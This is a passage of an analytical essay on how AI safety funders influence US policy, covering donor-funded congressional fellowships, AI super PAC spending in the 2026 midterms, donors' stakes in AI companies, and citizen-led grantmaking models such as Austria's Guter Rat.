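By autumn 2023, Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

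In 2025, the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a call for applicants to the 2027 class, mentions a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. It lists a base salary of $130,000 for most fellows and at least $190,000 for senior ones. Junior fellows, who can be placed only at think tanks, receive $78,000.

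Over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government, according to the same call. That figure includes jobs at think tanks, so it doesn't show how many alumni stayed in government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, gave an earlier figure of 100% for a similarly broad category. Some fellows did stay in government. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, hired its Horizon fellow full-time. A donor who pays for one year of someone's work may therefore help choose an official who stays long after the funding ends.

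### What critics showed in 2023 and 2025

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He also thought they should not draft laws or educate legislators on subjects where their backers might gain. He described Horizon's placements as the AI industry inserting its own staff into Congress, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. But his objection doesn't depend on those ties, because a funder may strongly want a licensing law even if it would never profit from one.

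David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide where they came from, and he compared it to a pro-Israel lobby using an arm's-length foundation to fund foreign policy experts in Congress. Horizon's website named fellows and the offices they worked in, which is evidence against concealment. But Skaggs's demand for "full disclosure" is reasonable, because voters still couldn't learn how much of a fellow's salary came from Open Philanthropy.

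Neither man had evidence that a fellow had changed a bill. Politico reported that fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI legislation, and cited an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among their duties. Photographs also showed at least two fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, at a closed Senate forum on AI. This shows that fellows had access and that drafting was part of their job, but not what they wrote or whether a senator accepted it. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow had worked on the licensing plan. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

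The Washington Examiner made a similar case about export controls on AI chips in 2025. In its own profiles, Horizon credited a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls" and described another fellow's research on the controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who had also hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act that August to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. The Senate added it to its annual defence bill, but the final version did not include it.

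The two profiles are good evidence that Horizon fellows worked on a policy that many effective altruists support. Open Philanthropy had funded an initiative on chip export controls. The evidence that the fellow in Banks's office influenced his bill is much weaker. The office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it, and the order of events doesn't settle the question. Many Republicans favour chip controls because they worry about China, and an office that already wants them has good reason to take a fellow who understands chips. Showing that the fellow influenced the bill would require drafts, emails or testimony from colleagues about what the fellow changed, and neither investigation produced any.

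### Horizon's replies

Horizon answers these charges by saying that it supplies people and stays out of policy. It told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. He also said that fellows had worked on subjects far from AI catastrophe, including Russian biotechnology and the government's free COVID tests. Fellows choose which hosts to approach, and Horizon doesn't assign them to offices. The hosts interview them, and most fellows get more than one offer.

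Zwetsloot also denied screening applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But according to Politico, an Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". In 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included the wording about shared interests.

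The two statements can both be true, because someone can find catastrophic risk interesting and still think that most fears about it are exaggerated. The Examiner reported that some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. But if a programme's founders and first funder are known for taking the risk seriously, it will attract more applicants who do too, even if it never asks about beliefs. Horizon could test for this by surveying each class on entry and publishing the results.

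Horizon's strongest reply is that the government is short of technical staff. No member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that "This government has starved for talent" at a graduation for a federal technology fellowship in July 2026, according to *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026). Zwetsloot argues that offices need in-house experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and hopes that programmes like his will one day be unnecessary. If Horizon closed, many offices would probably rely more on companies for technical advice, which would be unlikely to make them more independent.

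### Other fellowships

Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed to older programmes that place experts in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has done so since 1973. Scientific societies sponsor most of its congressional fellows, while federal agencies usually pay for the ones they host. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped AAAS pay for six AI fellows in Senate offices. These companies had a much more direct financial interest in AI legislation than a foundation has.

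TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists on Capitol Hill, said in *Where They're Serving* that its 2026 class was its 16th and that the 15 fellows would advise on AI, privacy, export controls and other subjects. Among placements whose party is clear, TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists eight with Democratic members or committee staff and six with Republican ones. One fellow for Senator Brian Schatz had led teen content safety for Facebook's app and was interested in standards for protecting teenagers online. That experience is useful to a legislator, but the placement also puts a former employee of a regulated company in the office.

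Horizon has financial ties to the programmes it is compared with. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation runs its own AI safety fellowship, whose members develop policy proposals rather than joining a government office. Its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) announced a class chosen from 3,700 applicants.

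The closest precedent in the executive branch involves Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In 2022, Politico reported that his philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid two people in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office's general counsel had raised ethical concerns because Schmidt had investments in fields the office dealt with. In 2023, Suresh Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's growing AI network in Washington to Schmidt's, calling it "the same playbook" in an interview with Politico.

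In summer 2026, Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced people who can start work on AI security immediately. Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026) lists pay of $170,000 to over $200,000, starting at $250,000 for senior fellows. In 2023, Zwetsloot warned against paying fellows so much that they would not later accept a government salary. The senior rate is well above the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, so the programme seems designed more to fill urgent gaps than to start careers.

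Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* lists the offices that handle AI security, some of them powerful, but doesn't say which will take fellows. It explains that the National Security Agency will decide which models count as "covered frontier models" under a 2026 executive order, and that the Commerce Department had just used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular model. A fellow at either agency could work on decisions that matter a great deal to Horizon's donors.

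The government also recruits technologists itself. The U.S. Digital Corps hires technologists early in their careers, and OPM's Tech Force, launched in 2025, hires them for limited terms. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who has introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, is recruiting an AI fellow directly for his personal staff in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

### Four questions for any placement

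Whether a placement is harmless or troubling depends on who selects the person, who directs the work, who can see where the money comes from, and whether the funder has an investment or policy goal at stake in the matter the person handles. An office that can choose among candidates and dismiss them keeps most of its control, but it can't choose someone the programme has already rejected. Disclosing the source of the money lets voters and rival advocates judge the arrangement.

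| Programme | Who selects | Who directs | Is the funding visible? | Does the funder have a stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Horizon, then the host | host | partly | yes, if the fellow works on AI rules |
| TechCongress | TechCongress, then the host | host | partly | depends on the donor and the subject |
| AAAS fellows with society sponsors | the society or AAAS, then the host | host | mostly | yes, on research budgets |
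| AAAS fellows with AI company money | AAAS, then the host | host | partly | yes, a commercial one |
| Schmidt-funded White House staff | White House office | White House office | little, before press reports | yes, through investments |
| Digital Corps, Tech Force | government | government | yes | no outside funder pays the salary |

Horizon does fairly well on selection and direction, because senators and agencies can reject its fellows and set their tasks. It does worse on visibility, because nearly half of its recorded grants came through donor-advised fund sponsors. Its result on the last question, conflict of interest, depends on the fellow's assignment. A fellow who helped distribute COVID tests had no obvious conflict, but one who worked on chip export controls was handling a policy that Open Philanthropy had paid others to promote.

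Most of the alternatives have problems too. The AAAS fellows funded by companies had a sharper conflict of interest than Horizon's fellows, because their sponsors stood to gain or lose money from the laws their hosts were writing. Government pay replaces the outside salary, but staff can still have other outside interests. Tech Force, for example, partners with technology companies, and some of its recruits will probably want to work for them afterwards.

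### Whether secondment is worse than lobbying

Secondment is more democratic than lobbying in one way, because fellows take instructions from an elected member or an agency instead of a client. The member or agency can change the assignment or end it. If a senator asks a Horizon fellow for the best case against licensing AI, the fellow is supposed to write it.

Legislators know to discount what a lobbyist tells them, but advice from a donor-funded colleague who shares the office and attends the same private meetings is easier to trust. The office may come to depend on that advice if nobody else there understands the subject. A House member can employ only 18 permanent staff, so most of them cover several subjects. A donor who pays for a full-time AI expert therefore also gives AI more attention in that office than the member's own budget would have bought, even if the donor never asks for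 anything.

Lobbying is also easier for opponents to see than the work of funded fellows. Paid lobbyists in Washington generally have to register, name their clients and report which issues they worked on. Fellows don't file such reports, so a civil rights group that disagrees with a draft may never learn that a fellow wrote it or who paid the fellow's salary.

Secondment is mostly a less visible form of influence, and it may be better than lobbying when the funder has no stake in the work. It becomes worse when a fellow drafts or negotiates rules that the funder is also campaigning for, because the funder's side then has someone inside government and its opponents don't know there is anything to respond to. The existing evidence places some Horizon fellows close to that situation, but doesn't show that any of them used their position to advance a donor's aims.

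Stretton proposes keeping fellows off any issue in which their funder has a policy interest. This would prevent the worst cases, but Horizon's AI fellows would have to avoid AI policy, the subject they were recruited for, and AAAS fellows would have to avoid science funding. A narrower rule could let fellows explain the technology and analyse proposals, but keep them from drafting or negotiating a measure promoted by a major donor or by a group the donor funds to lobby. For that rule to work, host offices would have to publish each fellow's name, subjects and sponsor, and the sponsor would have to name the people behind the donor-advised funds.

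## Industry money and the funders' own stakes in AI companies

Donors often say they have to fund AI policy work because companies and investors with billions of dollars at stake will spend heavily against regulation. Unless someone pays for the other side, they argue, legislators will hear mostly from these companies and investors. This counterweight argument rests on two assumptions that are open to doubt: that donors' money makes the contest fairer for everyone else, and that the donors are independent of the industry they want to restrain.

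### The case for a counterweight

AI investors took their election strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, that industry's main super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the leverage such groups have in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a similar network called Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) put its launch budget at $100 million and reported that it would oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry. At the end of March 2026, Leading the Future (2026) told the Federal Election Commission that it had $51.1 million in hand, enough to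 threaten many candidates at once.

Jacob Eliosoff runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community. He started giving to candidates because he worried that politicians would stay silent if they expected a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" to attack them (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI regulation, makes the same case. Its co-founder Brad Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios.

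Someone can make this argument without claiming to know better than voters, who have little reason to organise for a bill that would benefit each of them only slightly. Saunders-Hastings's allowance for gifts that counter stronger undemocratic influences seems to cover donors who organise on voters' behalf.

Reich distinguishes political giving from philanthropy, and his defence of foundations doesn't cover election spending because a campaign advertisement isn't an experiment for the public to judge. Tax law also treats the two differently, since donors can't deduct gifts to a super PAC. Both AI networks support Democrats and Republicans, but they are still trying to influence who holds office. Their donors therefore need a different justification, most obviously the counterweight argument.

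### What the two sides spent in 2026

The table uses FEC filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The election results come from Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | light regulation under one federal law that overrides state laws | stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to Public First Action; Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million to a super PAC |
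| Election spending | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, up to 22 October |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
| General election | lost all three competitive races it chose | its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |

Leading the Future spent more than Public First, but other groups were also campaigning for regulation. By Gage's count, which runs to 6 November, all the groups that wanted tighter rules spent $44.4 million, more than the $27.9 million spent by industry groups. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a third tally of $79 million for both sides together. The figures differ because the trackers stopped counting on different dates and included different groups.

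The most expensive fight was over Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent $5 million more supporting him than Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future defeated Bores but did not get a nominee more sympathetic to its position.

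After that, the AI super PACs mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest general-election expense was $5.2 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Every candidate targeted in the general election by two newer groups that favour regulation, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, also lost. Gage warns against crediting the groups' spending, because most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, also call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

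These results weaken the counterweight argument a little. If industry money can't reliably defeat candidates who favour regulation, those candidates have less need of wealthy donors to counter it. Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. But one very good year for Democrats is a poor guide to the next election, and Leading the Future still has over $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

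### Two sets of rich donors

Campaign finance reformers see little difference between the two networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) combines Anthropic's gifts with those of OpenAI's leaders and investors, for a total of over $180 million, and says all of it drowns out everyday Americans.

A more even contest between rich donors can leave ordinary citizens worse off. Suppose industry donors spend $40 million on a set of elections and a million citizens give $10 each. The industry supplies 80% of the money and the citizens 20%. If a few safety donors then add $40 million, each group of rich donors supplies 44% and the citizens' share falls to 11%. The industry no longer dominates, but rich donors together now supply 89% of the money, so candidates have more reason to spend their time on them.

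The spending also did little to help voters think about AI, and a voter who saw both sides' advertisements might have learned nothing about what either wanted Congress to do. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI super PACs with bland names had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven congressional candidates in Texas, and that their advertisements didn't mention AI. Two of the PACs it singled out, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, belong to Public First's network. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found contradictory partisan appeals. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

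Balancing industry money can still help citizens when most of them support the weaker side, as polls show they do on AI regulation. If fear of industry money keeps a senator from voting for independent safety standards, a donor who removes that fear brings the result closer to what most voters want. The donor doesn't have to win elections, as long as candidates no longer expect to face industry-funded attacks alone. But this argument wouldn't justify a donor who used the money to promote a strict licensing law that voters had never considered, or to choose between two candidates who both supported regulation, which is close to what happened in the Bores race.

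It also matters whether citizens can see who is paying. Super PACs have to name their donors, but the nonprofits behind them don't. Anthropic had given only $20 million of the money that one such nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised by the end of June, and most of the rest came from people the group hasn't named. Leading the Future has a similar nonprofit, Build American AI. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised over $140 million, far more than the $80.8 million in its super PACs' filings. Some of the difference may be pledges that were never paid, since Brockman later withdrew a planned $25 million gift.

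Anthropic gave Public First Action a second $20 million in July. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the group couldn't use either gift to influence any candidate's election. This restriction has a limited effect, because an organisation that pays for public education with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other income on elections.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

The counterweight argument also depends on donors being independent of the companies. In 2021, Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he said that he had invested to promote safety and that any returns would go "entirely" back into his philanthropic work. The article also described personal ties between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic as of 2023. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants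 on AI policy, held one of four seats on Anthropic's board, though its spokesperson said he had no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had just joined the trust that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. RAND called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

The funders also had links to OpenAI. Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016, and Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017. Asana and OpenAI also shared a board member.

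In October 2026, Curi still described Coefficient Giving as having close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Berger denies that it serves the company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said, as TNW reported.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Politico that it was "misguided" to think financial interests motivated its funders, staff or grantees. Moskovitz's pledge supports that claim, because he wouldn't get richer if Anthropic did well. But his philanthropy would have more to spend, which gives even a selfless funder a reason to want the company's shares to rise. The pledge also doesn't address conflicts of interest that come from friendship or marriage. Even a grantmaker who isn't thinking about money may find it hard to support a campaign against a company run by people they know and trust.

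Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, invested in Anthropic alongside Moskovitz. His policy has been, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He has argued that Anthropic would have raised the money anyway, so his investment did little to speed up AI and let him direct the returns to safety. He has also acknowledged hesitating because an investment can look like an endorsement. His argument is plausible for a company with well-known founders, but he still isn't independent, because owning part of Anthropic leaves him in a worse position to criticise it than someone who would lose nothing by doing so.

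These stakes matter most when safety advocates disagree. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a debate over whether to persuade AI developers to stop advancing their systems or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic and considers it the most responsible developer would profit from the second strategy and lose money from the first. The donor may sincerely prefer the second for other reasons, but outsiders can't tell how much the shares influenced that preference.

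Future donors, such as Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation, will have larger stakes in AI companies. If the OpenAI Foundation paid for an investigation of OpenAI, a damaging report could reduce the value of the foundation's endowment. The foundation could give the money to a separate body with full control over what to investigate and publish, but that body would still need to ask for more money when the grant ran out.

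However, employees don't always want what their employers want. The $48 million that Curi attributes to safety groups and individual donors includes gifts from an OpenAI researcher. Guardrails Alliance raises money from technology workers and, according to Gage, also from teachers' unions. Brockman withdrew his second gift to Leading the Future partly because OpenAI staff revolted. Some of the people with the most to gain from the industry's growth have therefore given money to restrain it. Their warnings are more credible because they know what the companies are building, but they are not necessarily representative of the public.

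### Whether safety rules protect the leading companies

Critics suspect that donors with ties to Anthropic or OpenAI support rules that would shut out those companies' rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Raji made this charge about licensing in 2023, and Venkatasubramanian told Politico that limits on who could do risky AI work would favour today's leading companies. Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources" and would exempt start-ups with less dangerous systems. Politico reported that many AI experts disputed this.

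Both sides can be right, depending on how legislators write the rule. California's SB 53 requires only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety protocols, as 404 Media notes. Suppose complying with such a law costs any covered company $20 million a year.

| Company's annual revenue | Cost of compliance | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | none | 0% |
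| $600 million | $20 million | 3.3% |
| $20 billion | $20 million | 0.1% |

The smallest company gains an advantage over the other two, as Open Philanthropy argued. But the rule burdens the middle company thirty-three times as heavily as the giant it is trying to catch, which is the critics' point. Legislators could reduce the problem by scaling the requirements with a company's revenue or the power of its models. Requiring a licence is more dangerous to competition than requiring companies to publish, because a regulator can refuse to grant one.

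The leading AI companies are divided over safety rules, though they would presumably welcome them if the rules mainly served their interests. Brockman helped pay for the largest campaign against regulation, although OpenAI would be among the companies best able to afford compliance. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", which counts against the theory that Anthropic wanted licensing to keep competitors out.

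Anthropic still faced the accusation in 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused it in 2025 of trying to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states. When Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 that Congress require outside testing of the most advanced models and let the government block risky training, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge fits the testing requirement better than the power to block training. Testing could favour companies that can easily afford it, but the power to block training would first affect companies attempting the most ambitious training, including Anthropic.

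Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges strong AI legislation much more likely after the Democrats' victory, so the details of that legislation now matter more. Legislators could check for regulatory capture by asking smaller developers what each rule would cost them. Safety funders could pay for an analysis of those costs, preferably by economists with no ties to Anthropic.

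### If AI shares fall

The field's growing reliance on AI fortunes creates another problem, even if every donor ignores their own interests. TNW points out that funding for outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. If their shares collapse, that funding shrinks too, perhaps just when it is most needed.

Suppose AI safety receives $2 billion a year, half of it from people whose wealth is in AI companies. If those shares fall by 80% and the donors keep giving the same proportion of their wealth, the total drops to $1.2 billion, a cut of 40%. If three-quarters of the money came from people with wealth in AI shares, the total would drop to $800 million, a cut of 60%. Research groups that had hired staff expecting funding to keep growing would have to lay off many of those employees.

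Tallinn sees an advantage in the same link, because his shares are worth most when AI is advancing quickly, which is also when he thinks safety work most needs money. If shares fell because the technology had disappointed investors, he would have less to give, but the danger would also be smaller. This hedge fails if shares fall for some other reason, such as a price war between AI companies. The systems would then be as powerful as before, and companies short of cash might cut their own safety teams.

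A successful safety campaign could also reduce the value of donors' shares in AI companies. A long pause in developing advanced AI would probably wipe out much of that value, so donors who had funded the campaign and kept their shares would have much less left to give. Moskovitz and Tuna are less exposed because their fortune came mainly from Facebook, although its parent company, Meta, also develops AI. Newer donors could protect the field's funding by selling some of their shares early and committing to multi-year grants. Selling would also leave them freer to support rules that AI companies' shareholders would oppose.

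## Giving the public a say in grants

A funder that sold all its shares in AI companies would still decide by itself which projects to fund. Donors can give up some of that control. The mildest step is to publish their reasons while still making every decision themselves. They can also let outsiders review their grants, give other people budgets to spend (regranting), ask a panel of citizens for advice, or let citizens or the people affected make binding decisions. AI safety funders have mostly tried the options that leave control with people they choose.

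### What AI safety funders already share

Coefficient Giving publishes an incomplete database of its grants, and the entries usually describe a project without explaining why it was chosen over other applications. Some applicants complain that AI safety funders don't score policy proposals against written criteria, so a rejected group can't tell what its proposal lacked. By contrast, programmes that distribute US federal money for homelessness services publish their criteria, the points each is worth and the applicants' scores. This lets outsiders argue about the criteria, but scoring may favour projects that are easy to measure, which is a problem for a funder that wants to back long shots.

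Outside reviewers could check a random sample of decisions. They would need to see rejected applications too, because a funder's blind spots affect what it turns down.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads its decisions among several evaluators. Each estimates how valuable the first dollars to an applicant would be and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant received more. The evaluators discuss and revise their estimates. A computer program then lets them take turns assigning small sums wherever each thinks the next dollars would be most valuable. Donors such as Tallinn decide how much weight each evaluator gets and make the final decisions.

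This process favours projects that one evaluator loves over projects that everyone mildly likes. Suppose six evaluators each control $1 million, and five of them think a project is worthless. The project would get nothing in a majority vote, but under the fund's process the sixth evaluator could give it up to $1 million.

Regranting goes further, because each person can spend a budget without the others' agreement. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which belonged to the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave budgets to more than 100 people. Grantees still relied on a single source of money, and the programme ended when the exchange collapsed that November. Manifund runs a smaller programme in which regrantors publicly post their grants and the reasons for them.

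More decision-makers can find more good projects. If each of ten regrantors has an independent 30% chance of noticing an unusual but promising idea, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. But they will all miss it if they share the same blind spot. Some effective altruists urged Open Philanthropy to try regranting because so many of its large alignment grants went to organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, where grantmakers and grantees often knew one another socially. One sceptic replied that the regrantors would probably be the people already getting grants.

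Even a varied group of regrantors would answer only to the donor who appointed them. A citizen who thought all ten were neglecting fraud or surveillance would have no more power to replace them than to replace Coefficient Giving's staff.

### The Guter Rat

Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress whose family founded the chemicals company BASF, gave up much more control. Austria had abolished inheritance tax in 2008, and she wanted other citizens to redistribute her inheritance since the government wouldn't. In January 2024, 10,000 randomly selected Austrians received a letter about the money. According to The Nation (2024), the letter came with a survey, and anyone who returned it could be chosen for an assembly of 50. A polling firm selected members to be representative of Austrian society, and Engelhorn had no say in the assembly's decisions.

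She put €25 million in a trust account before the first meeting. The assembly, called the Guter Rat für Rückverteilung (Good Council for Redistribution), could not fund unconstitutional or inhumane groups, profit-making projects or political parties. Members could otherwise spend the money as they liked.

The council's members met in Salzburg for six weekends between March and June. Each received €1,200 a weekend, twelve times what Austria's climate assembly had paid, according to *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung* (Haselmayer and Schindler, 2024), a study of the members that the council commissioned. The organisers also provided childcare and interpreters. If everyone attended every weekend, the members' pay totalled €360,000, or 1.4% of the money they gave away. Experts lectured for much of the first two weekends. Members then formed groups by theme, looked into organisations and proposed grants.

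The money went to 77 organisations, an average of about €325,000 each. The BBC's *Citizens group decides fate of heiress' fortune* lists the largest grant as €1.6 million to the Austrian Nature Conservation Federation and the smallest as €40,000 for data-based reporting on climate change. The Catholic aid organisation Caritas and the Momentum Institute, a left-wing think tank, also received money. The Irish Times (2024) reported that women's refuges, homeless shelters and youth work benefited too, and that €1.07 million went to Attac Austria, which campaigns for economic reform.

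Members chose the grants, but Engelhorn had already chosen the sum and the subject, the distribution of wealth. People who didn't care about inequality had less reason to return the survey, and every member who answered the opening questionnaire said the topic was important to them. The choice of experts may have mattered too, and about 40% of the members who answered the closing questionnaire would at least partly have liked to hear different ones. The grants to left-wing groups may therefore not be what Austrians in general would have chosen.

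Of the 39 members who answered questions at the end, 34 called the council a very good thing, and about six in ten said that discussion had at least partly changed their minds. But 11 members didn't answer, and about a fifth of those who did thought some people had too much influence. One interviewee described members offering to support each other's proposals in return for votes. Another said that a dominant member had pushed through organisations with little connection to the group's theme, because the others were too tired to do more research. A third interviewee, from the same group, remembered its work as harmonious and well researched.

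*Guter Rat für Rückverteilung* (Haselmayer 2024), a companion survey of 1,002 people in Austria, found that about half had heard of the council. Of those, 60% thought it was a good or very good thing and 8% thought it was bad. More people approved of its choice of projects (49%) than disapproved (14%). But only 41% considered it representative, and 36% called it a media show. Just a quarter knew that Engelhorn hadn't picked the members herself, so the lottery that chose them couldn't reassure the rest.

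News coverage may have contributed to that. *Über Reichtum berichten* (Theine, Verita and Gartiser, 2025) examined 162 items in German-language media and found that they often focused on Engelhorn as a person, even though she had given up control of the money. About 17% of the positions identified in the coverage were criticisms of the council's aims or methods.

### A citizens' panel with an AI safety budget

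A similar panel that could spend Coefficient Giving's money on anything would probably give little to AI safety, since few people rank AI as the most important problem. If the panel had to spend the money on AI, it would probably choose differently from the current staff. Members who heard from both Redwood Research and the critics of hiring algorithms might well fund both. Work on scams, jobs and children's use of chatbots would probably get more money than it does now. But these are guesses based on polls, and people sometimes change their minds after several weekends of discussion.

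This approach would be very hard to scale. The Guter Rat's €25 million was worth about $27 million, so distributing $1 billion in the same way would take 37 councils. A single council would have to choose nearly 3,000 grants of the same average size. A panel could instead divide the budget into large shares, such as 60% for controlling advanced AI and 40% for auditing systems already in use, and leave the choice of projects to staff. This would be practical, but staff would keep considerable power, because "controlling advanced AI" could cover many kinds of research.

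Panels are also slow. The Guter Rat took five months from the first letters to the last weekend, while Coefficient Giving approved its first $10 million for Tsimerman's institute in 12 days. A panel that set priorities once a year would not have to delay individual grants. But it would need another arrangement for research too dangerous to publish, since 50 randomly chosen people can't easily judge a biosecurity proposal whose details they aren't allowed to see.

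### What is known about participatory grantmaking

The Guter Rat is an unusually bold case of participatory grantmaking, in which people outside a funder help decide on grants meant for their community or field. In *Participatory Grantmaking*, Ang, Abdo and colleagues (2023) reviewed the evidence and found that participants' power varies widely. At Foundation North in New Zealand, ten young Pacific leaders recommended grants, but the chief executive made the final decision. New York City's health department trained 15 residents to review proposals. The residents picked 16 finalists, members of the public voted for nine, and the residents made the final choice after looking at the votes.

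*Participatory Practices & Grantmaking* (2021) surveyed 148 large American foundations. According to Ang and colleagues, it found that 83% involved outsiders in some way, but only 11% let grantees make funding decisions. Foundations were also more likely to involve people they already funded than members of the public or residents affected by their grants. Nearly half said they lacked the capacity to do more.

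Grantees who help decide where money goes may favour themselves, as an experiment by the Paul Ramsay Foundation in Australia illustrates. The foundation let ten organisations rate one another's projects and gave AUD 150,000 to each of the five with the highest ratings. It later gave the group another AUD 1 million to share among themselves or give to outsiders, and they used it for a learning network for six of the ten. The network may have been a sensible use of the money, but organisations outside the group had no vote. The process also took two years of workshops.

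In their review, Ang and colleagues conclude that the evidence neither supports nor disproves the claim that participation makes grantmaking more effective, and that participation moves bias from funders to participants instead of removing it. Two of the co-authors had helped run the Australian programme, and the foundation paid for the review, so they had little reason to play down the programme's success.

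One Project (2025) is much more confident, saying in its literature review that communities that control funding achieve "measurably better outcomes". But the review groups grantmaking with other models, such as participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. A city whose residents choose which park to repair can see the result within a year or two. Porticus, a philanthropic organisation, also favours participation but acknowledges significant gaps in knowledge about its long-term effects.

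Research on the Guter Rat has a similar gap. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on how taking part affected people's views about redistribution and their own role in democracy. The experiment can show how the council affected its members, but not whether the 77 organisations it funded used the money better than organisations chosen by a foundation's staff would have.

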